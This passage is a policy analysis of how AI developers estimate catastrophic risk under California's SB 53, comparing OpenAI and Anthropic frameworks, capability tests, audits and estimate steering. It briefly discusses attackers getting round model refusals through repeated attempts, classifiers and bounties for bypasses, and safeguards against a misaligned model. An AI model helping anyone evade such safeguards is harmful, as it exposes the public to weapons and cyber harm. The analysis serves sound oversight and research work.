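The record should therefore include each person's estimate and the reason for the difference. The assessor who chose 35% might expect a larger crowd, which researchers can investigate, or might count temporary blindness as a serious injury, which is a legal question. Two assessors might agree on 21% and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks a missed catastrophe is three times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is nine times as bad. Someone with authority has to choose between those judgments, and the record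 should name that person.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decision the group needs, and company leaders can accept or reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees the leaders, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework doesn't expressly require a record of members' individual estimates or dissents. If four members thought a model had crossed a threshold and the chair disagreed, the written reasoning might mention only the chair's view.

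The newer governance framework requires OpenAI, when it accepts a risk, to write down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the chemical attack, with a cut-off of 25% and the median still at 15, one such condition is a log standard deviation above about 1.8, which would change the decision. An assessor who thinks 1.5 is too low can then argue about whether the right figure is above 1.8 without reopening the whole estimate.

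## Turning scenario findings into a developer's safety framework

After a developer decides that a scenario passes the statutory threshold, it must identify which model ability would make the scenario a serious possibility, so that testers can check each new model for it. Repeating the full casualty estimate for every release would add little, because a new model doesn't change factors such as the weather or the number of people in a building.

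### From a scenario to a test

Suppose that someone with basic scientific training tries to start an outbreak of a known disease. A developer could turn this scenario into a test in five steps (all the figures are illustrative):

1. Break down the risk. People like this make ten attempts a year. Without a model, 1% of attempts succeed at the laboratory work, and 2% of those also succeed at everything else. If every completed attack causes more than 50 casualties, the yearly chance of one is 10 × 1% × 2%, or 0.2%.
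2. Find the step that a model could change most. Here it is the laboratory work, where novices usually fail and a model could answer their questions.
3. Choose how much risk to tolerate. If the developer's cut-off is 1% a year, the risk reaches it when laboratory success rises from 1% to 5%.
4. Describe the ability in words, such as "enough help for a novice to make a known biological threat".
5. Choose a quick test that stands in for the ability, such as a set of questions about laboratory problems, and fix in advance the score that counts as a warning.

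The last step is the least certain, because nobody knows which score corresponds to 5% success in a laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with AI did no better on the main measure than novices with only the internet, although one of the models they used had already outscored most virologists on written questions.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning scores on every model the framework covers. If the results leave doubt, it can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. Its testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. Under the company's newer Frontier Governance Framework, a low score on the automated tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but OpenAI does not treat a high score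 as proof that the model has it.

A cyber scenario is harder to convert because one ability can affect several steps. In the earlier software-supplier example, the agent broke in 20% of the time, and the attack had a 2% chance of causing a $1.6 billion loss. If a better agent broke in 50% of the time and nothing else changed, that chance would be 5%. But a better agent would probably also hide the corrupted update and disable backups more effectively. Under the earlier assumptions, a highly capable agent had a 19% chance of causing the full loss.

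The developer should therefore define the ability as completing the whole attack without guidance, and test it with a full simulated attack as well as separate hacking puzzles. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is fairly close to this definition. A model reaches it if it can automate either complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations.

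### What OpenAI and Anthropic count as severe

The choice of scenarios depends on how much harm a company considers severe. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The April 2025 edition kept the dollar figure but changed the casualty threshold to the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

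The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, uses much lower thresholds. It covers risks of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage or losses from a single incident.

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives no general casualty or dollar figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, announced in December 2025. According to Anthropic, that document sorts model capabilities into tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

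| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | "Severe harm" | "Severe harm", including harm of the statutory size | "Catastrophic", in its plain meaning |
| People | Thousands dead or gravely injured | More than 50 deaths | No general figure; novel weapons are compared with COVID-19 |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | $1 billion in property damage or losses | No figure |
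| Attacker, for known weapons | Novice with basic relevant training | The same | Person or group with a basic technical background |
| Attacker, for novel weapons | Expert | Expert | Team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021, for novices | The same | Best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons |
| Probability | Considered when judging safeguards; no numerical cut-off | Estimated along with severity; no numerical cut-off | Described in words, such as "significantly more likely" |

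Both companies use fixed baselines, but the dates differ. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes help from 2023 models, which could already explain a good deal of science. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available before ChatGPT, so OpenAI would count that same help as added by AI.

In 2025, Google DeepMind used "critical capability levels", which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and asked whether its model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. xAI relied heavily on how often its models answered dangerous requests, which tests safeguards as much as ability.

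OpenAI's figures may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

### Harms that fall between the two sets of numbers

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, the casualty threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is 40 times the statutory one. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the framework's dollar threshold is 200 times the statutory one.

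Some of the worst events described earlier fall into this gap. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the Tokyo sarin attack caused 54 to 68 deaths and critical or severe injuries in total. NotPetya cost more than $10 billion, though it isn't clear how much of that was property damage. A similar event that a model contributed to might well count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but the harm would be far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

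A scenario can also exceed OpenAI's dollar threshold but not the statutory one, because OpenAI counts economic damage and the law counts property damage. Lloyd's hypothetical attack on a payments system costs $3.5 trillion in lost output, far above OpenAI's threshold, but it might destroy very little property. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", which would probably support counting stolen funds and perhaps destroyed data. It is less clear that lost sales would count.

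OpenAI addresses the gap in two ways. A footnote in the Preparedness Framework says that the company's wider safety work also covers many less severe harms. The Frontier Governance Framework adopts the statutory harm threshold directly, which lowers the amount of harm by a factor of at least 40. But its upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the older High and Critical capability definitions almost word for word, and its cyberattack tiers are very similar to the older ones.

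For contagious diseases, that may be reasonable. Someone who can make and release a contagious agent might cause 60 casualties or 60,000, and the model's help would be much the same. The argument is weaker for other kinds of attack:

- In a cyberattack, the loss depends on how many customers a supplier has as well as on how well it protects itself. An agent that could break only into poorly protected companies might fall short of OpenAI's second tier and still cause a $1.6 billion loss.
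- OpenAI's second and third tiers for weapons describe biological and chemical threats but not nuclear or radiological ones, which SB 53 also covers. OpenAI says nuclear weapons work is hard to study outside classified settings and faces physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. That reasoning applies less well to radiological weapons, which don't need fissile material. In Amazon's study of written attack plans, only the radiological plans met the company's definition of material uplift.
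- Both companies pair novices with known weapons and experts with novel ones. A skilled group making a known chemical weapon fits neither description well, although such groups accounted for most of the risk in the earlier illustrative comparison.

Safeguards designed for novices would usually hinder the skilled group too, because a filter that blocks a dangerous question blocks it for everyone. But a model might help a skilled group with one difficult step before it can guide a novice through the rest. It would then be below the threshold that triggers those safeguards, so they would not yet be in place.

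OpenAI's newer framework also mentions only deaths, while SB 53 counts both deaths and serious injuries. In the illustrative chemical attack scenario, about 21% of attacks cause more than 50 casualties. If one casualty in three dies, only about 6% cause more than 50 deaths, so a tester who counted only deaths would miss about 70% of the attacks that exceed the statutory threshold. OpenAI's definition could still cover injuries, because it introduces its figure with "including", but the company could remove the doubt by adding them.

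Anthropic's two thresholds have a similar gap in scale. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could cause events comparable to or worse than COVID-19, which killed millions of people. CB-1 concerns known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which Anthropic does not quantify. A chemical release with 60 casualties is not catastrophic in the plain sense of Anthropic's term, but a novice might need much the same help to carry it out as to carry out a larger attack. Anthropic's protections for CB-1 would therefore probably cover the smaller attack, however the policy defines "catastrophic".

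### The same attack under three standards

The severity standard can determine whether a scenario enters the framework. Suppose the building in the illustrative chemical attack holds 3,000 people. The table compares each reading of the scenario with the statutory threshold and with OpenAI's older definition, taking "thousands" to mean at least 2,000.

| Reading | Casualties | More than 50? | At least 2,000? |
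|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Plausible case (95th percentile) | 177 | Yes | No |
| Expected outcome | 46 | No | No |

A developer that used the worst case would have to include the scenario in its framework, whether the framework was written for SB 53 or aimed at thousands of casualties. It would then name the ability involved, build a test for it and perhaps delay a model that did well on the test. If the developer used the plausible case, it would include the scenario only in the SB 53 framework. If it used the expected outcome, it would leave the scenario out of both, and its testers might never look for the ability.

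About 21% of these attacks exceed one definition's threshold of 50 casualties, but only about one in 1,800 reaches the other's threshold of 2,000. A company could therefore honestly call the larger outcome implausible even if the smaller one were a serious possibility.

OpenAI also applies tests that the statute doesn't. Under the Preparedness Framework, it tracks a kind of ability most closely if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is net new if the actor in the scenario could not have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. The chemical attack might qualify if a novice carried it out, but not if a well-funded group did, because Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the 1990s.

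These criteria apply to a whole category of ability, so one scenario that meets them can bring others in the same category under the framework. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry together because a biological attack could kill thousands, and it says it builds safeguards against both. But it prioritises biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category, so a model that is unusually good at chemistry but weaker at biology could look safer than it is.

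### How a company words a CB-1 finding

In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 "as having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2 capabilities. The finding concerns what the model might help someone do, so a reader still has to connect it to SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. If the model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon, it is hard to rule out a catastrophic risk under the law.

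The words "treat as" let Anthropic act without proving that the model has the ability. It did this in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to a new model before determining that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to improve them through use. It has since released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, again "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", according to its transparency page.

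After a CB-1 finding, Anthropic applies safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and measures against theft of the model. For a CB-2 model, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

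Anthropic recommends more than this for the whole industry. It thinks the developer of a CB-2 model should make a strong case that neither using the product nor stealing the model would make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security that could withstand many state-sponsored groups. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, because it believes that if careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

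The same finding used to have firmer consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 for an understandable reason, but readers can no longer infer from a finding alone that the company will stop if its safeguards fall short.

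A capability finding also describes the model before safeguards, while SB 53's definition concerns the risk from what the developer does with the model. Suppose, in the illustrative disease scenario, that an unprotected model raises novices' laboratory success from 1% to 10%, which raises the yearly chance of an attack with more than 50 casualties from 0.2% to 2%. If safeguards prevent nine out of ten attackers from getting useful help, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.38%. That is below the developer's 1% cut-off but almost double the risk without the model.

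This calculation depends on the claim that safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, which is difficult to test. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the refusal rate alone can't show what share of attackers the safeguards would stop, because one attacker can make many requests. If someone had ten independent tries, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 59%. The real chance could be much lower, because OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors suspicious accounts.

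### Should developers test for ability or for risk?

A developer could set a risk threshold instead of limiting what a model can do. A risk threshold caps the likelihood of a given amount of harm, for example at a 1% yearly chance of more than 50 casualties. SB 53 specifies an amount of harm but not a maximum likelihood.

Capability thresholds are much easier to use than risk thresholds. Testers can give two models the same questions in an afternoon, and another laboratory can repeat the test. A risk estimate also requires guessing how many people would attempt an attack. Tests also need to be fast. OpenAI says in the Preparedness Framework that it can now release better models more often than ever, so it needs automated tests that can keep up.

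The main objection is that a capability threshold depends on a link to harm that the developer may never have demonstrated. If a company announces that its model scored 58% against a limit of 60%, an outsider can check the score but not whether 60% corresponds to any particular risk of 50 deaths. The company may not know either, particularly if it chose the limit because an expert had scored 60%.

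Even a sound link can become outdated. In the disease scenario, the developer calculated that a 5% success rate in the laboratory would bring the yearly risk to 1%. The calculation assumed that 2% of the people who succeeded in the laboratory would also complete the other steps. If better tools raised that share to 4%, a 2.5% laboratory success rate would bring the risk to 1%. A tester who still used the old limit would pass a model that raised laboratory success to 4%, although the yearly risk would be 1.6%.

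Companies can also move a threshold by rewording it. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026, shortly before it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of that level. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that the model could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and the new wording may describe more exactly what the company had always meant. But Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it would arguably have been harder to place such a model below the threshold under the older wording.

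OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to halt development of any model that reached its Critical threshold until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but Astra reached the threshold in September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI said it was still rewriting the framework. The company had defined the capability well enough to recognise it, but had to decide much of its response after it already had the model.

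*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. It also suggested that some thresholds might be too high, especially for cybersecurity, the only category in which crossing a threshold triggered safeguards against a misaligned model.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed using risk thresholds alongside capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk was acceptable, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. They thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide releases directly, but could play a larger part if the estimates improved. They also argued that regulators would ultimately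 be better placed than companies to set the acceptable level of risk.

Later attempts to directly measure risk support their caution. For example, Anterola and colleagues' yearly total for cyber harm couldn't show whether any one incident would pass $1 billion. If a developer used such figures to approve or block models, changing one uncertain input could reverse its decision.

Anthropic has moved some way towards judging risk as a whole. Its policy now calls for strong arguments that a model is safe, and no longer ties each threshold to a fixed safety level. In an early 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the threat from automated AI research, the models' abilities and the safeguards, then assessed the overall risk. This shows more of the reasoning than a test score does. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and without a numerical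 limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether a "low" risk is low enough.

Koessler and colleagues' division of labour seems the best of these approaches for SB 53, provided that the developer publishes how it derived the test from the risk limit. In the disease scenario, the developer would state the ten attempts a year, the 2% chance of completing the other steps, the 1% cut-off and the evidence connecting a test score with laboratory success. Some details would have to stay private because they could help an attacker, but those four items could mostly be published.

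California has not decided how much of this it will expect. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks among the choices the state must make early. The state could ask each developer to date the reasoning behind every capability threshold and redo it whenever new evidence doubles one of the inputs. Under that rule, the rise from 2% to 4% in the disease scenario would have required a new limit before the next model reached the testers.

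## Checking someone else's assessment

When a developer reports that a scenario is below the statutory threshold, it has usually chosen the scenario, the attacker, the baseline and the estimation method itself. An auditor, official or outside reader checking the finding starts with much less information, and the law determines how much more they can get.

### What each reviewer can see and do

The public in California sees only summaries, and SB 53 doesn't require those to include a casualty figure. The Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential summaries on internal use, normally every quarter. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the office must review reports of safety incidents but has no similar duty to review these confidential summaries. The July text of the US House's FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to review both kinds of document.

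California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Private individuals can't sue over noncompliance, but whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. Whistleblowers matter because an employee may be the only person willing to tell an official that the full assessment is weaker than its summary.

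California's Attorney General could enforce the state's ban on misleading statements against an honest but careless estimate, because good faith alone is not a defence. The FRONTIER Act would ban only inaccurate statements that a developer knowingly made in its transparency report, so it probably would not cover a careless estimate.

| Reviewer | Access | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Public reader in California | Redacted summaries | Publish criticism or alert officials |
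| California Office of Emergency Services | The same, plus summaries on internal use | Read them, with no express power to demand the full assessment |
| California Attorney General | Public documents, whistleblower reports and evidence from a lawsuit | Sue for penalties |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Unredacted material reasonably necessary for the audit | Report whether the developer complied with the act |
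| FRONTIER Act auditor (proposed) | Unredacted material, staff and systems | Report whether the developer followed its framework |
| FRONTIER Act verification organisation (proposed) | Unredacted material, staff and systems | Judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

California has also begun to regulate the reviewers. Random Length News describes SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, as a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire a reviewer.

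### Whether an Illinois audit reaches the choice of scenario

Illinois auditors will see far more than members of the public in California. The auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

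Complying with the act includes following the developer's own framework, so the audit largely checks whether the developer did what it committed to do. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to consider a novice attacker, use its previous model as the baseline and compare its best estimate with 50 casualties. An assessment that did all this would comply, even if those were poor choices. If the developer had committed to consider every foreseeable attacker, an assessment of novices alone would deviate from the framework, and the auditor would have to report the deviation if it was material.

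An auditor could also object to a framework that never mentions a baseline, because the act requires it to describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, and without a baseline it arguably doesn't. But a clear description of a bad method would probably pass. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, because the act requires disclosure and doesn't give the state power to decide which models are good or bad.

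The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. That organisation could object to the choice of scenario or baseline even if the developer had followed its framework exactly.

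The verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the organisation a good reason to report doubts, though it might also report trivial ones to protect itself.

### An order of review

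A reviewer can work through five questions in this order:

1. Does the assessment state its standard of severity, such as a median, a 95th percentile or a chance of more than 50 casualties?
2. Which scenarios did the developer leave out, and why?
3. Do the attacker and the baseline match the evidence?
4. Does the range of estimates include the threshold?
5. What single change would reverse the finding?

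The standard comes first because a casualty figure is unclear without it, and readers can often spot its omission in a published summary. The list of rejected scenarios comes before the calculations because even a perfect estimate of one attack can't show that a model is safe if the developer ignored a worse one. Good reasons for leaving out a scenario include a statutory exclusion and evidence that it is very unlikely, but calling it "unrealistic" without explanation isn't enough.

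### Reviewing a faulty assessment

Here is a short invented assessment, in which every figure is illustrative:

> A person without specialist training uses the model to release a toxic chemical in a crowded building. The estimated harm is 45 casualties. The model increases the attacker's chance of success by one-tenth over last year's model. The assessor finds that the scenario falls below the statutory threshold.

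The assessment doesn't say what kind of estimate 45 is. If casualties follow the same kind of lognormal curve as in the earlier chemical example, with a log standard deviation of 1.5, the answer makes a large difference:

| Meaning of 45 | Chance that a successful attack causes more than 50 casualties |
|---|---|
| Maximum | None (the curve would have to stop at 45) |
| 95th percentile | About 4% |
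| Mean | About 21% |
| Median | About 47% |

Suppose the developer replies that 45 is the median. Nearly half of successful attacks would then pass the threshold, although the finding is "below".

The reviewer next asks for the list of scenarios, which includes the same attack carried out by a small group of trained chemists. The developer marked this scenario "unlikely" without giving a figure. The developer's own tests show that skilled users get useful help from the model, so the assessment should include this group.

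The baseline is also wrong for this purpose. Last year's model already helped novices, and comparing the new model with it hides that help. The reviewer asks for the attacker's chance of success with only the public internet, and for estimates of how often each kind of attacker would try:

| | Novice | Skilled group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One every five years | One every 20 years |
| Success with the public internet | 2% | 20% |
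| Success with last year's model | 4% | Not needed here |
| Success with the new model | 4.4% | 30% |
| Successful attacks with more than 50 casualties | 47% | 77% |

Multiplying down each column gives the yearly chance of an attack with more than 50 casualties. For novices with the new model, that chance is 0.2 × 4.4% × 47%, or about 0.42%. The next table corrects the baseline and adds the skilled group, ignoring the small chance that both groups succeed in the same year.

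| Version of the assessment | Yearly chance at the baseline | With the new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.38% | 0.42% | 0.04 points |
| Public internet as the baseline | 0.19% | 0.42% | 0.23 points |
| Skilled group added | 0.96% | 1.57% | 0.61 points |

The corrected increase is about 16 times the original one, and the reviewer hasn't disputed a single test result.

The assessment also gives no range. With a median of 45 casualties and the same spread, 90% of successful novice attacks would cause between about four and 530 casualties, so the threshold falls well within the range. The developer's own figure is so close to the threshold that a crowd 15% larger would raise it to about 52 and reverse the finding. If the estimate had been five casualties, the crowd would have to be more than ten times as large to reverse it.

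Looking for a single decisive change also shows where more evidence would help. If skilled groups tried once every 200 years instead of once every 20, the total yearly chance with the new model would fall from 1.57% to about 0.53%. The reviewer should therefore question the estimate of how often these groups try before spending weeks studying how the chemical spreads.

The reviewer can conclude that the developer hasn't supported its finding, but can't conclude that the model poses a catastrophic risk until someone decides whether 1.57% a year is "material". The reviewer can usefully report that the finding is unsupported, name the three faults and give the corrected figures. If the developer knew that 45 was a median and still published "below the threshold", it would struggle to defend that statement as reasonable.

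### Do numerical thresholds invite steering?

If a developer estimates 45 casualties and the threshold is 50, a reviewer might suspect that the developer chose the estimate to stay below the threshold. Researchers have looked for similar behaviour in US government agencies, which face more scrutiny when a new rule is expensive.

A 1993 executive order requires agencies to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, before issuing them. Rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more also need a more rigorous cost-benefit analysis. Agencies first judge whether a rule is significant, and OIRA has ten days to disagree. An agency that wanted to avoid a difficult review would therefore have a reason to underestimate a rule's economic effect.

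Nou (2013), in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review*, theorized that agencies might protect their decisions from the president by classifying a rule as unimportant, issuing guidance instead of a rule, or submitting a poor analysis that takes OIRA longer to check. In 2011, for example, the Department of Agriculture classified as "not significant" a rule requiring its contractors to certify that they and their suppliers obeyed labour laws. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the rule raised new legal issues and should have gone to OIRA. The dispute doesn't prove that the department was avoiding review, since the order's definition of significance leaves plenty of room for honest disagreement.

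Some evidence supports the suspicion. *OIRA Avoidance* (2011), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, concluded that agencies may understate costs to avoid review, but it relied on a sample of data and interviews with two former OIRA officials, which is little evidence for judging a whole government. Mendelson and Wiener (2014) listed that tactic among ways to avoid OIRA, along with splitting an expensive rule into smaller ones, but their list doesn't show how often agencies use these tactics. *Evaluating Responses to Agency Evasion of OIRA* (2014) says it remains unclear whether evasion is widespread, and notes that agencies may have good reasons to cooperate.

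The most direct statistical test found no clear evidence of steering. Acs and Cameron's *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and “OIRA Avoidance”* covers 18 agencies subject to OIRA review and seven exempt independent commissions from 1995 to 2010. If agencies were splitting or disguising expensive rules, those that OIRA reviewed more heavily should have produced fewer rules above $100 million and more below it. They did produce more of the smaller rules, but the fall in expensive ones could not be distinguished from chance.

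That result doesn't rule out steering. On average, the agencies in the study started only about two of the most expensive rules per two-year Congress, so a few doctored estimates would be hard to detect. A count of rules also can't show whether an agency lowered one estimate from $105 million to $95 million.

Nou and Stiglitz found that over two decades, agencies increasingly combined several subjects in one rule instead of splitting them into separate rules. Agencies may have had other reasons for doing this, but the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mainly wanted to keep each rule small.

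Outside scrutiny seems to affect how agencies behave. Raso (2019), in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, found that agencies skipped requirements such as inviting public comments more often when a lawsuit was less likely, and did so for more than 90% of rules when the threat of a lawsuit was low. A developer might similarly take less care over an assessment that nobody could challenge, although the requirements Raso studied are unrelated to the $100 million threshold.

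An AI developer has a stronger financial motive than an agency to stay below a threshold, and no body like OIRA reviews its classification within ten days. But a figure just below 50 doesn't prove manipulation, because some honest estimates will fall there. A reviewer should ask when the developer chose its standard, whether it changed any inputs after seeing the first result, and whether it split one attack into several.

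Officials could also check whether estimates across many assessments cluster at or just below the threshold. Suppose 40 assessments estimate between 40 and 60 casualties, and 30 of them are at or below 50. If estimates were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this favourable to developers would happen only about once in 1,000 times. Smaller tolls may be naturally more common, so the pattern would justify examining the files but wouldn't prove that developers had skewed their estimates. California officials can't run this test if the summaries contain no numbers.

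### What California may change

The three state laws give reviewers different tools. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, says they look deliberately coordinated, with California requiring transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding the audit. All three rely on frameworks that developers write themselves, and a consensus on this approach is emerging, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

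The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, defends much of this approach. It argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in bad policies while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report treats the law as a first step and says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

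Carnegie's argument is a persuasive reason not to write one fixed testing method into law, but a less persuasive reason to leave the severity standard open, since a state could require every developer to report the chance of more than 50 casualties without telling it how to test a model. Verification also depends on people who can move between companies and government. One of the report's writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. All three worked on the report before moving, but their moves show how small the pool of experts is.

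On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from a four-person expert panel that would go further than SB 53. According to Random Length News, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several other proposals:

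- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.
- It would consider having officials assign auditors to companies.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- Whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees.
- Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

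The baseline standards could matter most for threshold assessments. If they specified a measure of severity, a set of attackers and a comparison case without language models, they would prevent all three faults in the invented assessment. General standards for "safety" would leave those choices to developers. Independent testing would give reviewers better evidence of what a model can do, but someone would still have to estimate casualties from the test results. The shutdown power would help most when danger was already apparent, though officials would want a sound assessment before using it.

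These recommendations would become law only if the legislature passed them. State lawmakers can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally required outside audits, but SB 53 left them out. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, predicted in February that the audit requirement might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

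### Objections to outside review

Critics of the Illinois audit say that few people are qualified to do it. Before the bill became law, the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) argued that the infrastructure for credible audits did not exist anywhere. Latham & Watkins partly agrees, noting that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues call for a wider range of skills, from cybersecurity to mental health.

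The shortage is a good reason to phase in audits, as Illinois has done, but a weaker reason to abandon them. The FRONTIER Act would let a verification organisation hire specialists for part of the work while remaining responsible for all of it. Some checks also need little technical knowledge, such as asking whether 45 is a mean or a median, or noticing that last year's model is a convenient baseline.

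Developers can also reasonably worry about confidentiality, since a full assessment may contain trade secrets or details useful to an attacker. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises. But an auditor who can't take the figures away may be unable to rerun the calculation. A fair compromise would be to let the auditor run it on the developer's computers and publish the result. The FRONTIER Act would require verification organisations to disclose any material limit on their access, so that officials could tell whether a review was restricted.

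The most serious objection is that auditors depend on the companies they judge. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies "to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

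Illinois bans financial interests between a developer and its auditor, and doesn't let the auditor's pay depend on the result. Neither rule stops a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, which Anthropic has endorsed. Having the state choose the auditor would go further, because a company could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business. Officials might choose badly or face political pressure, but that seems a smaller danger than letting each company choose its own auditor.

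O'Shaughnessy has a different concern, that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing done only for show. Both could be right, since a requirement to answer specific questions is harder to evade than a requirement to hire an auditor, which a superficial review can satisfy. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their work. A reviewer who knew that another would see how they had handled the 45 casualties would have a reason to ask what the number meant.
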